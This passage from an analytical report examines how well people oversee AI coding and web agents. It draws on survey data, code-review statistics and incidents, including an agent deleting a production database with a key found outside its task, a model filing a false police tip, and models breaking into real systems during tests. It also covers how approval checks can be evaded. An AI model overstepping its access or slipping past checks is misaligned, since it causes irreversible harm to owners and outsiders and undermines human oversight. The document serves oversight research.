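Customers notice when auto mode's check wrongly blocks an action, but they get no notice when it wrongly allows one. A wrongly blocked action stalls the job and appears in a list of recent denials, and Anthropic invites the user to report it. Complaints will therefore mostly be about excessive strictness, and a company that responds to them will tend to loosen the check. The attacks Anthropic commissions give it reason to tighten the check, but only as long as it keeps paying for them.

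No settled method exists for an outside audit. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security most needs. The respondents ranked frameworks for managing and auditing what agents may do third in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell audits or tools for overseeing agents.

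Customers are deciding which approvals to keep. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who uses it for all his coding but reads every code review before it goes out under his name. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports limiting human approvals, because approval fatigue can make a system that sends every action to a person less safe than one that sends only some.

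A short list still covers only the dangers somebody thought of in advance. A person can find out what the check wrongly allows only by examining actions it approved, and by then the agent has already taken them.

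## Whether people check the results once they stop approving the actions

An engineer who stops answering permission prompts may still read everything the agent produces. If she does, and can reject a bad change before the team merges it, she loses little by giving up the prompts. This argument for looser approval holds only if people examine the finished work and that work shows what the agent did wrong.

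### What developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

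The 61% is less worrying than it sounds because it includes every developer who often approves at least one of the survey's seven types of action without a close look. The share of all respondents who did this for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of those approvals are sensible, since a harmless request that a developer has seen many times doesn't need close study.

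Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it by checking actions more closely or adding safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with approval habits for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Those who granted more autonomy in planning, architecture or security work scrutinized every type of action less, while autonomy in documentation and research was not linked to approval habits.

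Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 46 developers knew of none, and the result doesn't show that hearing about an incident makes anyone careless, since people who follow security news may just judge their own habits more harshly. The 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than the others for six of the seven types of action, which is more worrying.

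The respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research platform Prolific, and 64% live in the United States. Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't ask which actions developers had pre-approved in their settings, so we can't tell from it how many actions never produced a prompt.

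### Actions that leave no trace in the code

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a test that fails when a customer's card has expired. While looking for the cause, the agent opens a settings file that contains the password to the live customer database. It connects to the database, deletes 200 records it assumes are leftover test data, and then fixes a date comparison in one line of code. The pull request shows only the corrected line. The line is right and the tests pass, so the engineer accepts it.

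A pull request shows the diff, which is the difference between the old and new versions of the project's files. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the diff doesn't show that the agent saw the password, which may now also be in the session log. The diff doesn't show the deletion of the customer records either, because they are in a database outside the project. If 20 of an agent's 100 harmful actions don't appear in the diff, a perfect code reviewer who sees every pull request can catch at most 80.

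A log of the agent's commands would show both actions, but only 20% of the developers surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents do. Coding tools often keep a transcript anyway, but Claude Code deletes the transcripts on a user's machine after about 30 days (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*). An engineer who notices the missing customers two months later may therefore have nothing to check.

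Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Alternatively, cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions.

### Passing tests and other shortcuts

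When the mistake is in the code, the reviewer still has to recognise it. In the same survey, 51% said problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents write. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also found agents' code hard to review, and some coped by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They deliberately chose experienced, frequent users, so they expect other people to have more trouble. With seventeen interviews, they can show that some developers take this shortcut, but not how common it is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% said they relied on automated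 tests when reviewing, but people can rely on tests without treating a pass as proof that the code is correct.

Passing tests are even weaker proof when the agent wrote them. If the agent wrongly assumes that a discount applies before tax, and writes both the calculation and its test, the test will pass. Tests can also pass by luck. Manji describes an engineer who ran an agent-built change five times on their own machine and saw one test fail three times, although it had passed in the automatic run the team relied on.

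### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI, and ten months later they had. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

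The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Throughout the period, a person approved roughly half of pull requests with no comment.

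People reviewed more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the growth in volume, so the share they reviewed fell. Out of every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. At 3.1 times the volume and 68% coverage, they would review about 211 and skip 99. On this rough calculation, the number people reviewed more than doubled, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

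It is harder to tell how closely reviewers looked. Comments are only a rough measure, since a silent approval might follow an hour of careful reading. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals, and the median size of a change rose from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. Some of that extra time was probably spent waiting. Across the company, the queue for reviews with written comments never returned to its earlier speed.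 Overall delays fell in 2026 because the company let more changes bypass human reviewers.

Other companies report similar pressure, though they also sell AI products. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume at Salesforce grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests got substantive comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% do now. The AI presumably wrote the additional comments, so the increase doesn't show that people are checking more, although a person still has to approve each change.

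Companies also disagree, sometimes internally, about what human reviewers should do. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that AI handle the detailed review while people judge whether a change does what was planned and whether its risk is acceptable. But according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic's engineers still have to understand every line of code an agent writes, at least "for now".

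### What a stable revert rate can show

Programmers revert a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it broke something. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased. If human reviewers had been the only thing stopping a large number of obvious faults, reverts should have risen sharply. He and colleagues see the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It doesn't show that the human reviews had been useless, because the AI reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people used to catch.

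A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. A slow leak of customer data may go unnoticed for a year. Code that works but nobody can maintain may never cause a revert. In the example of the expired card, nobody would revert the corrected line, because the line was fine and reverting it wouldn't bring back the 200 customers.

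He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code base than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors may just have been busier. The data didn't show which change had made a fix necessary.

The number of failed changes can also rise while the share that fail stays the same. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts grew about 1.4-fold and total pull requests about 1.8-fold. The share of pull requests reverted fell, but the company had more failed changes to deal with, and customers are affected by the number of failures.

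### Agents' pull requests in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found visible human participation in only 16%. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. The 16% figure is weak evidence that agents' work goes unchecked, because it includes pull requests that nobody merged and treats a silent approval as no review.

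Merged code matters more for oversight because it can do harm. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for code written by people. This is the best evidence that people have not given up checking agents' results, at least in public projects.

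| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| A person visibly took part, same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 30% | 31% |
| Merged without human review, February 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 12% | about 14% |
| Merged without human review, average project over the whole period (Agarwal and colleagues) | 35% | 31% |
| Merged after review only by the author or the person who started the agent, average project (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40% | 22% |
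| Merged after somebody else took part, average project (Agarwal and colleagues) | 25% | 48% |

The last two rows make the results less encouraging, because the person who started the agent is often the only one who looks at its code. Agarwal and colleagues point out that she is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing her own work if it counts as a tool. Either way, she is badly placed to notice that her request was a mistake.

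People can also review an agent's work without paying close attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

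Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would still inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But if the agents' code improved, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more and comment less, and the study didn't measure code quality. Agarwal and colleagues treat Yu and colleagues' result as contrary to their own. Both could be right, since more pull requests may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

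There is also evidence that people put extra effort into reviewing AI-generated code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect more care or more faults to correct.

### What an approval record leaves out

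In counts like these, an approval from a person's account is generally treated as that person's own. Manji, the technical lead of a three-person engineering team at the startup Bashi AI, checked whether this was true of his own team. In two weeks of October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into its main code base (not counting routine updates by a bot), and each had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person had looked at.

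Approvals from the other engineers' accounts didn't always mean that a person had reviewed the whole change either. One engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and may well have missed whatever the agents missed. They also approved two pull requests on condition that a fix would be made, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. These examples from one tiny company can't show how common such approvals are, but they do show that approval records can overstate human review.

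The account an agent uses may also affect how strictly people treat its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared people's and agents' pull requests in five projects where almost all the agent work came from one product, Devin. Among pull requests that nobody else had approved, the projects merged 61% of those written by people, usually because the author merged them, and 12% of those written by the agent. In one project, the same deletion of code was merged under a human author's name but stalled under a bot account. Claude Code's scheduled tasks open pull requests under their owner's name, so they may be treated more leniently.

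### Evidence from outside software

There is very little evidence about other kinds of work. Dhanorkar and colleagues write that most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks in controlled studies. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. That finding is suggestive, but it is based on self-reports about how people treat an AI's answers, and the study didn't measure how many of an agent's emails, bookings or payments people later checked.

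People may well check less in work outside software, which often lacks the tests and version comparisons that make software easy to supervise. An agent that answers customers may leave only a folder of sent messages, which doesn't show what else it read or changed. On the other hand, an email is much easier to read than 1,000 lines of code, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may complain.

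## Whether mistakes by unattended agents are noticed in time

When nobody reviews an agent's work, people usually discover a mistake when it breaks something, an outsider complains, or someone later searches the logs. In three well-documented cases from 2026, people learned of the mistake almost at once, after ten weeks, and after about seven months.

### The PocketOS database

The nine-second database deletion mentioned earlier happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a practice version of the live system. The agent ran in the editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it came across a login that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage,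 at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It deleted the volume with a key it had found in a file unrelated to the task, as Aquino recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026), an IBM article.

The key was created for adding and removing web domains, according to a post on bubbles.town, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. The volume had the same name in staging as in the live system, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the live database, so the agent deleted both.

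This run was attended. Crane told Aquino that he was watching from his computer and began to wonder what had happened when texts arrived because systems were going down. He had written safety rules into the project's settings, but he had no chance to review the deletion, and apparently nobody had checked what the key could do. Crane wrote in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". He had started the run himself, so he meant that the agent went beyond its task.

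Crane noticed the deletion too late to stop it, but the harm turned out to be largely reversible. PocketOS relied on a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that, according to Railway's founder, the deletion went through an older interface, which the company has since fixed.

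Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and he presented its answer as a written confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The answer is weak evidence about the cause, and less reliable than the log of the agent's commands, because the model produced it after the deletion and may simply have given a plausible explanation.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

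Anthropic disclosed the second case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On the night of July 18, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

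The model had access to the live internet, and people had reviewed its instructions but not its individual actions. The instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably didn't foresee that a made-up example entered in a form could be treated as testimony.

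Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, while reviewing records of old tests. It had begun that review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left the tests it considered less risky until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a critical commentary on the case. Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip. After finishing its technical review, it told the police, on October 7 by their account or October 8 by its own. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

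Nobody at the police department had noticed it either, because the website's filter had marked the tip as spam and no officer read it until Anthropic contacted the department. The police said their safeguards had limited the damage, since people review tips before passing them on. But no reviewer saw this tip before Anthropic got in touch, so the case doesn't show whether one would have recognised it as false. The harm was minimal, as Anthropic says, but nothing Anthropic did limited it.

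A slow review also leaves time for a mistake to happen again. In other tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*. The department hadn't processed any of them when the problem was discovered. If somebody had noticed the May application and changed the test before August, the other 19 would probably not have reached the department.

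### Break-ins during security tests

The longest known delay among these cases occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A testing partner had built the exercises, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Evidently no one had confirmed that the connection was off.

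Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent, and disclosed them on July 30. The search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

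In the terms used earlier, this was a failure of coverage. The search left out those transcripts because nobody knew they belonged in it, and the gap came to light only during preparations for an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic, Claude had not tried to hide anything, so the evidence had been available for seven months to anyone who looked.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full-time would need about 85 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript, so a company with this many runs has little choice but to automate the review.

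The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is an easy test. If detections are independent, a search that detects only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and one that detects half would find them all about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it designed the search.

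Anthropic published that result on September 9, nineteen days before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in. Together they show that a company can search hundreds of millions of records for its most serious kind of incident and leave other mistakes undiscovered.

### Why some mistakes surface sooner than others

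| | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | The agent's owner | Almost no time | The owner and its customers |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | 72 days | The police |
| Break-in from January | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | About seven months | An outside organisation |

Owners seem to find out quickly when an agent's mistake disrupts their own work, and slowly or never when it affects only other people. PocketOS noticed the deletion because its own service stopped working. The earlier cases of the mass-deleted Gmail inbox and the cloud outage caused by Amazon's Kiro also disrupted their owners' work. The false tip did not inconvenience Anthropic, and the police could not have known that an AI system had written it.

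If Dana's support agent deletes the queue of customer requests overnight, she will notice early the next morning. If it sends one customer's address to another customer, her morning summary may look normal, and she will learn of the mistake only if a customer complains or she happens to open that night's transcript.

Noticing a mistake sooner doesn't necessarily mean noticing it in time. Crane had less than nine seconds to prevent the deletion, so even a very attentive owner would probably have failed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, but could still have it withdrawn before any investigator acted on it. In both cases, what mattered was how long the harm could still be prevented or reversed. That depended on Railway's off-site copies and a police spam filter, neither of which was part of anyone's plan for overseeing the agent.

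### Would approval or narrower access have prevented them?

A permission prompt might have saved the PocketOS database, since Crane was there to answer it. But the volume's name also existed in the staging environment, so deleting it could have looked like a reasonable step in a staging task. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and the danger here was less obvious. An automated check might have done better, since some such checks block deletions of cloud storage that the user hasn't asked for.

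Narrower access would have been much more dependable. If the key had worked only for web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database, whether or not anyone was watching. Standing credentials need attention even if the owner never gives them to the agent, because the agent found this one by itself. A recent backup under a separate login would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have shortened the roughly 30-hour disruption.

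In the Philadelphia incident, anyone who read the form before submission would almost certainly have refused to send it, because it contained an invented sighting in a real murder case. But the test was automated and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m., and having a person approve each form would have defeated much of its purpose. Blocking form submissions or running the test on stored copies of web pages would have been more practical. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

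A travel company's agent may have to submit visa forms as part of its job, so its owner can't block all submissions. She could tell it to fill in each form and wait for her approval before the last step, but this works only if the agent recognises the last step. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude a similar instruction, and Claude submitted the form anyway several times because it expected another confirmation page. To make the pause reliable, the software around the model would have to hold back each submission until she approves it.

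Requiring a person to approve each command would probably have helped least in the security tests. The task was to break into a network that everyone, including Claude, wrongly believed was simulated, so the reviewer would have seen Claude doing what the exercise required. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but the people running the tests thought they had already done this. Limits on access therefore need to be checked to confirm that they work.

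Narrower access might also have prevented the Kiro and Replit incidents. Kiro got past Amazon's approval rule with access inherited from an engineer, and denying Replit's agent write access to the live database could have enforced the freeze it broke. In all of these cases, a technical limit looks more promising than another instruction or prompt, though it is easier to see which permission an agent should not have had after the agent has misused it.

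Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay as well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so somebody should learn of such an event immediately instead of months later. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also says that it tested newer tools on the cases in its October report and that they blocked all of them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test doesn't show how many new kinds of mistake the tools would catch.

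### What the incident record leaves out

Time to detection can be measured only for mistakes that somebody detects, so incident records make detection look better than it is. Suppose that companies' scheduled agents make 1,000 harmful mistakes in a year, of which 200 disrupt the owner's own work and 800 affect only outsiders. Owners notice 90% of the first group within a day and 5% of the second group after about two months. The record will contain 180 quick discoveries and 40 slow ones, so anyone who studies it will find that owners typically discover mistakes within a day, although nobody has noticed 780 of the 1,000. These numbers are invented, but any incident record will be skewed this way if disruptive mistakes are easier to notice.

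Companies also have to disclose what they find. In a security test in May, Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Google says the model stopped each time. Anthropic published its own cases in unusual detail, so it may appear to have more accidents than competitors that search or publish less. It also decided which of its cases were serious. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification.

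Estimating the risk of a typical run requires knowing the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The number of runs is rarely known, but it is for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first search of its own security tests found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, a rate almost 10,000 times lower.

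Much of that gap must come from differences in what each organisation counted. The institute gave the model a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, and counted any harmful step outside the exercise. Anthropic looked for break-ins across a much larger and more varied set of tests, and missed some of the relevant transcripts. Both organisations had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Neither rate is a sensible estimate for an agent that sorts a company's support requests.

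None of the three main cases involved an ordinary company's agent doing its regular work overnight. Crane was at his desk in one, and the other two took place in tests. One of the lesser cases in Anthropic's October report did come from real work, when a Claude model helping a researcher with a statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic found that mistake because it was already reviewing its records. Since few developers log or audit what their agents do, many other companies would be much less likely to find a similar mistake, and the agent might not detect it either.

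## Ways to keep human oversight effective

Narrower access would probably have prevented most of the incidents above, but people still have to check what an agent does with the access it has. Besides using automated checks, firms can limit access in advance, ask people to make fewer, larger decisions, test whether reviewers notice mistakes, and change reviewers' working conditions. Researchers have tested few of these measures with agents, and hardly any with agents that run unattended.

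| Measure | What it mainly improves | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials that expire | Leaves fewer harmful actions to catch | Incidents suggest it would help, but there are no trial results |
| Access that shrinks when conditions change | Coverage in unfamiliar conditions | One developer's tests with a simulated broker |
| Approval only for risky actions | Detection, because people see fewer prompts | Simulations without human reviewers |
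| Approval of plans and checkpoints | Share of harm that people can still stop | Usage data, and an experiment that measured time |
| Batch review | Coverage and detection | Small experiments: faster review, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Planted errors | Knowledge of the detection rate | One large experiment, but not as a routine practice |
| Review times and rejection rates | Early warning of falling detection | Researchers have measured them, but not tested them as a remedy |
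| Breaks, rotation and practice without AI | Detection | Only argued for |
| Reviewers who don't gain from approval | Detection | Only argued for |

### Credentials that expire

Giving an agent its own account makes its actions easier to review, because the log would show whether a user or an agent running one of their scheduled tasks deleted a folder, for example. NIST also wants each agent's identity linked to the person or system that operates it, so that the log shows who was responsible.

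Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user with limited permissions. An extension requires anyone presenting an access token to prove they hold a matching secret key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. Consumer services are harder to protect, because a shop can't easily tell a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password.

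Short-lived credentials are awkward for a nightly job because something has to issue a new one at 2 a.m. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system, AgentBound, to do this. The owner signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and when the permission ends. The delegation only allows AgentBound to issue a temporary credential for each run, and can't itself be used to open a database or send an email.

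Before each run, AgentBound fetches the current version of the owner's rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution. Each temporary credential covers one task, expires soon afterwards and records which version of the rules applies.

Suppose the engineer who connected an agent to a customer database in March had signed a delegation that lasted until the end of June. When the firm added medical information to the database in May, someone could have added a rule against reading it, and AgentBound would have applied that rule from the next weekly run. When the delegation expired, someone on her old team would have had to decide whether the sales report still justified the access.

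AgentBound also checks each action during the run against the agent's credential, the owner's rules, and information the receiving website or service provides about the action, such as whether it can be undone. Each check can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest result applies. In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its credential covers the launch, but the owner's rules require a review, so the agent must wait for a person. If the credential had not covered the launch, human approval could not have authorised it.

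Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any test results. They acknowledge that AgentBound can't control an agent that reaches a service by another route, as happened at PocketOS when the agent found a stray key. The system also depends on well-written rules. Renewal could also become a habit, and an owner who has to renew 40 delegations every quarter may sign them as carelessly as she once clicked through prompts.

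### Access that depends on current evidence

An expiry date takes no account of what happens before it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's permissions should shrink as soon as the evidence that justified them stops applying. The central rule is:

*evidence counts now = the evidence is still valid AND it applies to current conditions*

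A safety test from March may be genuine and up to date but not show how an agent will behave in conditions the test did not include. Evidence that is genuine, up to date and relevant to the agent's conditions supports claims, such as that the agent can trade safely without supervision. The owner's policy then grants permissions based on those claims, up to a limit the owner has set.

Shajari tested this on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000 while the market resembled the one in which the agent had been evaluated. Shajari then switched to an unfamiliar market without changing the agent or its credentials. The limit fell to $1,000, live trading stopped, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its permissions when the familiar market returned. Under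 a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live after the same change, with a $5,000 limit.

Another test concerned approvals that go out of date. The system numbers each set of permissions and attaches that number to every approved order. When the permissions shrank after an order was approved, the system rejected the order before it reached the broker. This check is useful for unattended agents because an approved action may wait in a queue for hours while conditions change.

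The proposal would bring people back in when conditions are unfamiliar, which is probably when oversight is most needed. But the 48 scenario tests come from the system's own designer, and they show only that the software follows its rules, not that the rules prevent losses. Shajari also did not compare the system with simpler ones. Somebody has to list the relevant conditions in advance, and the system has to detect when they change. In the database example, it would restrict access in May only if someone had set it to check for new kinds of data. Shajari also warns that an attacker could stop an agent from working by repeatedly triggering false alarms.

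### Fewer prompts, chosen by risk

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common way to reduce the number of approval requests. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions without asking and logs them. It notifies the user of medium-risk actions and gives her a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. The user can't cancel in time if she is asleep or away, so an unattended agent would have to hold medium-risk actions until she returns.

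Such a scheme could cut the prompts Dana sees from 1,800 a month to between about 6 and 14. The lower figure is based on *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which analysed 355,942 actions by coding agents and found that 0.3% matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The higher figure uses Anthropic's broader estimate of 0.8%, mentioned earlier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also argues for stricter control of irreversible tasks. It adds that a task whose result is easy to verify requires less trust in whoever carries it out.

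People may pay more attention to each prompt, but they no longer see the actions that the policy allows automatically. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation in which the system asked for an average of only 0.75 approvals per harmless task. But an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time, because the policy allowed each piece without asking. A limit on the total stopped the attack every time. The approvers were simulated, and the best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people would tire.

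People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, with agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful managers could therefore write quite different approval lists. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that broad categories block safe actions and very detailed ones are hard to maintain.

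The prompts that remain also have to be understandable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Auto-approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts, such as one that named a script without showing what it would do, played a part in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches. A refusal would be more useful if it ruled out the result, such as deleting the customer list, rather than just one command that produces it.

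### Approving plans and setting checkpoints

People seem more willing to challenge a plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, but part of this gap may exist because users reject safe plans when they prefer a different design. A fairer test would show some people a plan with one dangerous step and others the same step as a permission prompt, then compare how many object.

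Plans also leave out details that can cause harm. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a command's exact values. For example, an owner might approve a plan to delete accounts that have been inactive for two years, but the agent might get the date comparison backwards and delete the active accounts.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents strayed from their plans, the more their final reports resembled the plans instead of the work. An owner who approves a plan and then reads only the report could therefore fail to notice that the agent did something else.

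Checkpoints during the task can catch such departures earlier. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses when to check by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In an experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checks at the points the model chose reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment did not measure how much harm people prevented.

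A checkpoint in the middle of the night would leave the job waiting for hours. The owner can avoid this by having the agent prepare changes overnight and carry them out after she approves them in the morning. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends drafts, trial runs and staged execution wherever the task allows. This raises the share of harmful actions that a person can still stop, but it delays the work, so it doesn't suit urgent tasks such as shutting out an intruder at 3 a.m.

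### Reviewing work in batches

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. Seeing related actions side by side can reveal a pattern. One misfiled support request looks like an isolated mistake, but 30 of the same kind suggest that the agent has misunderstood a rule.

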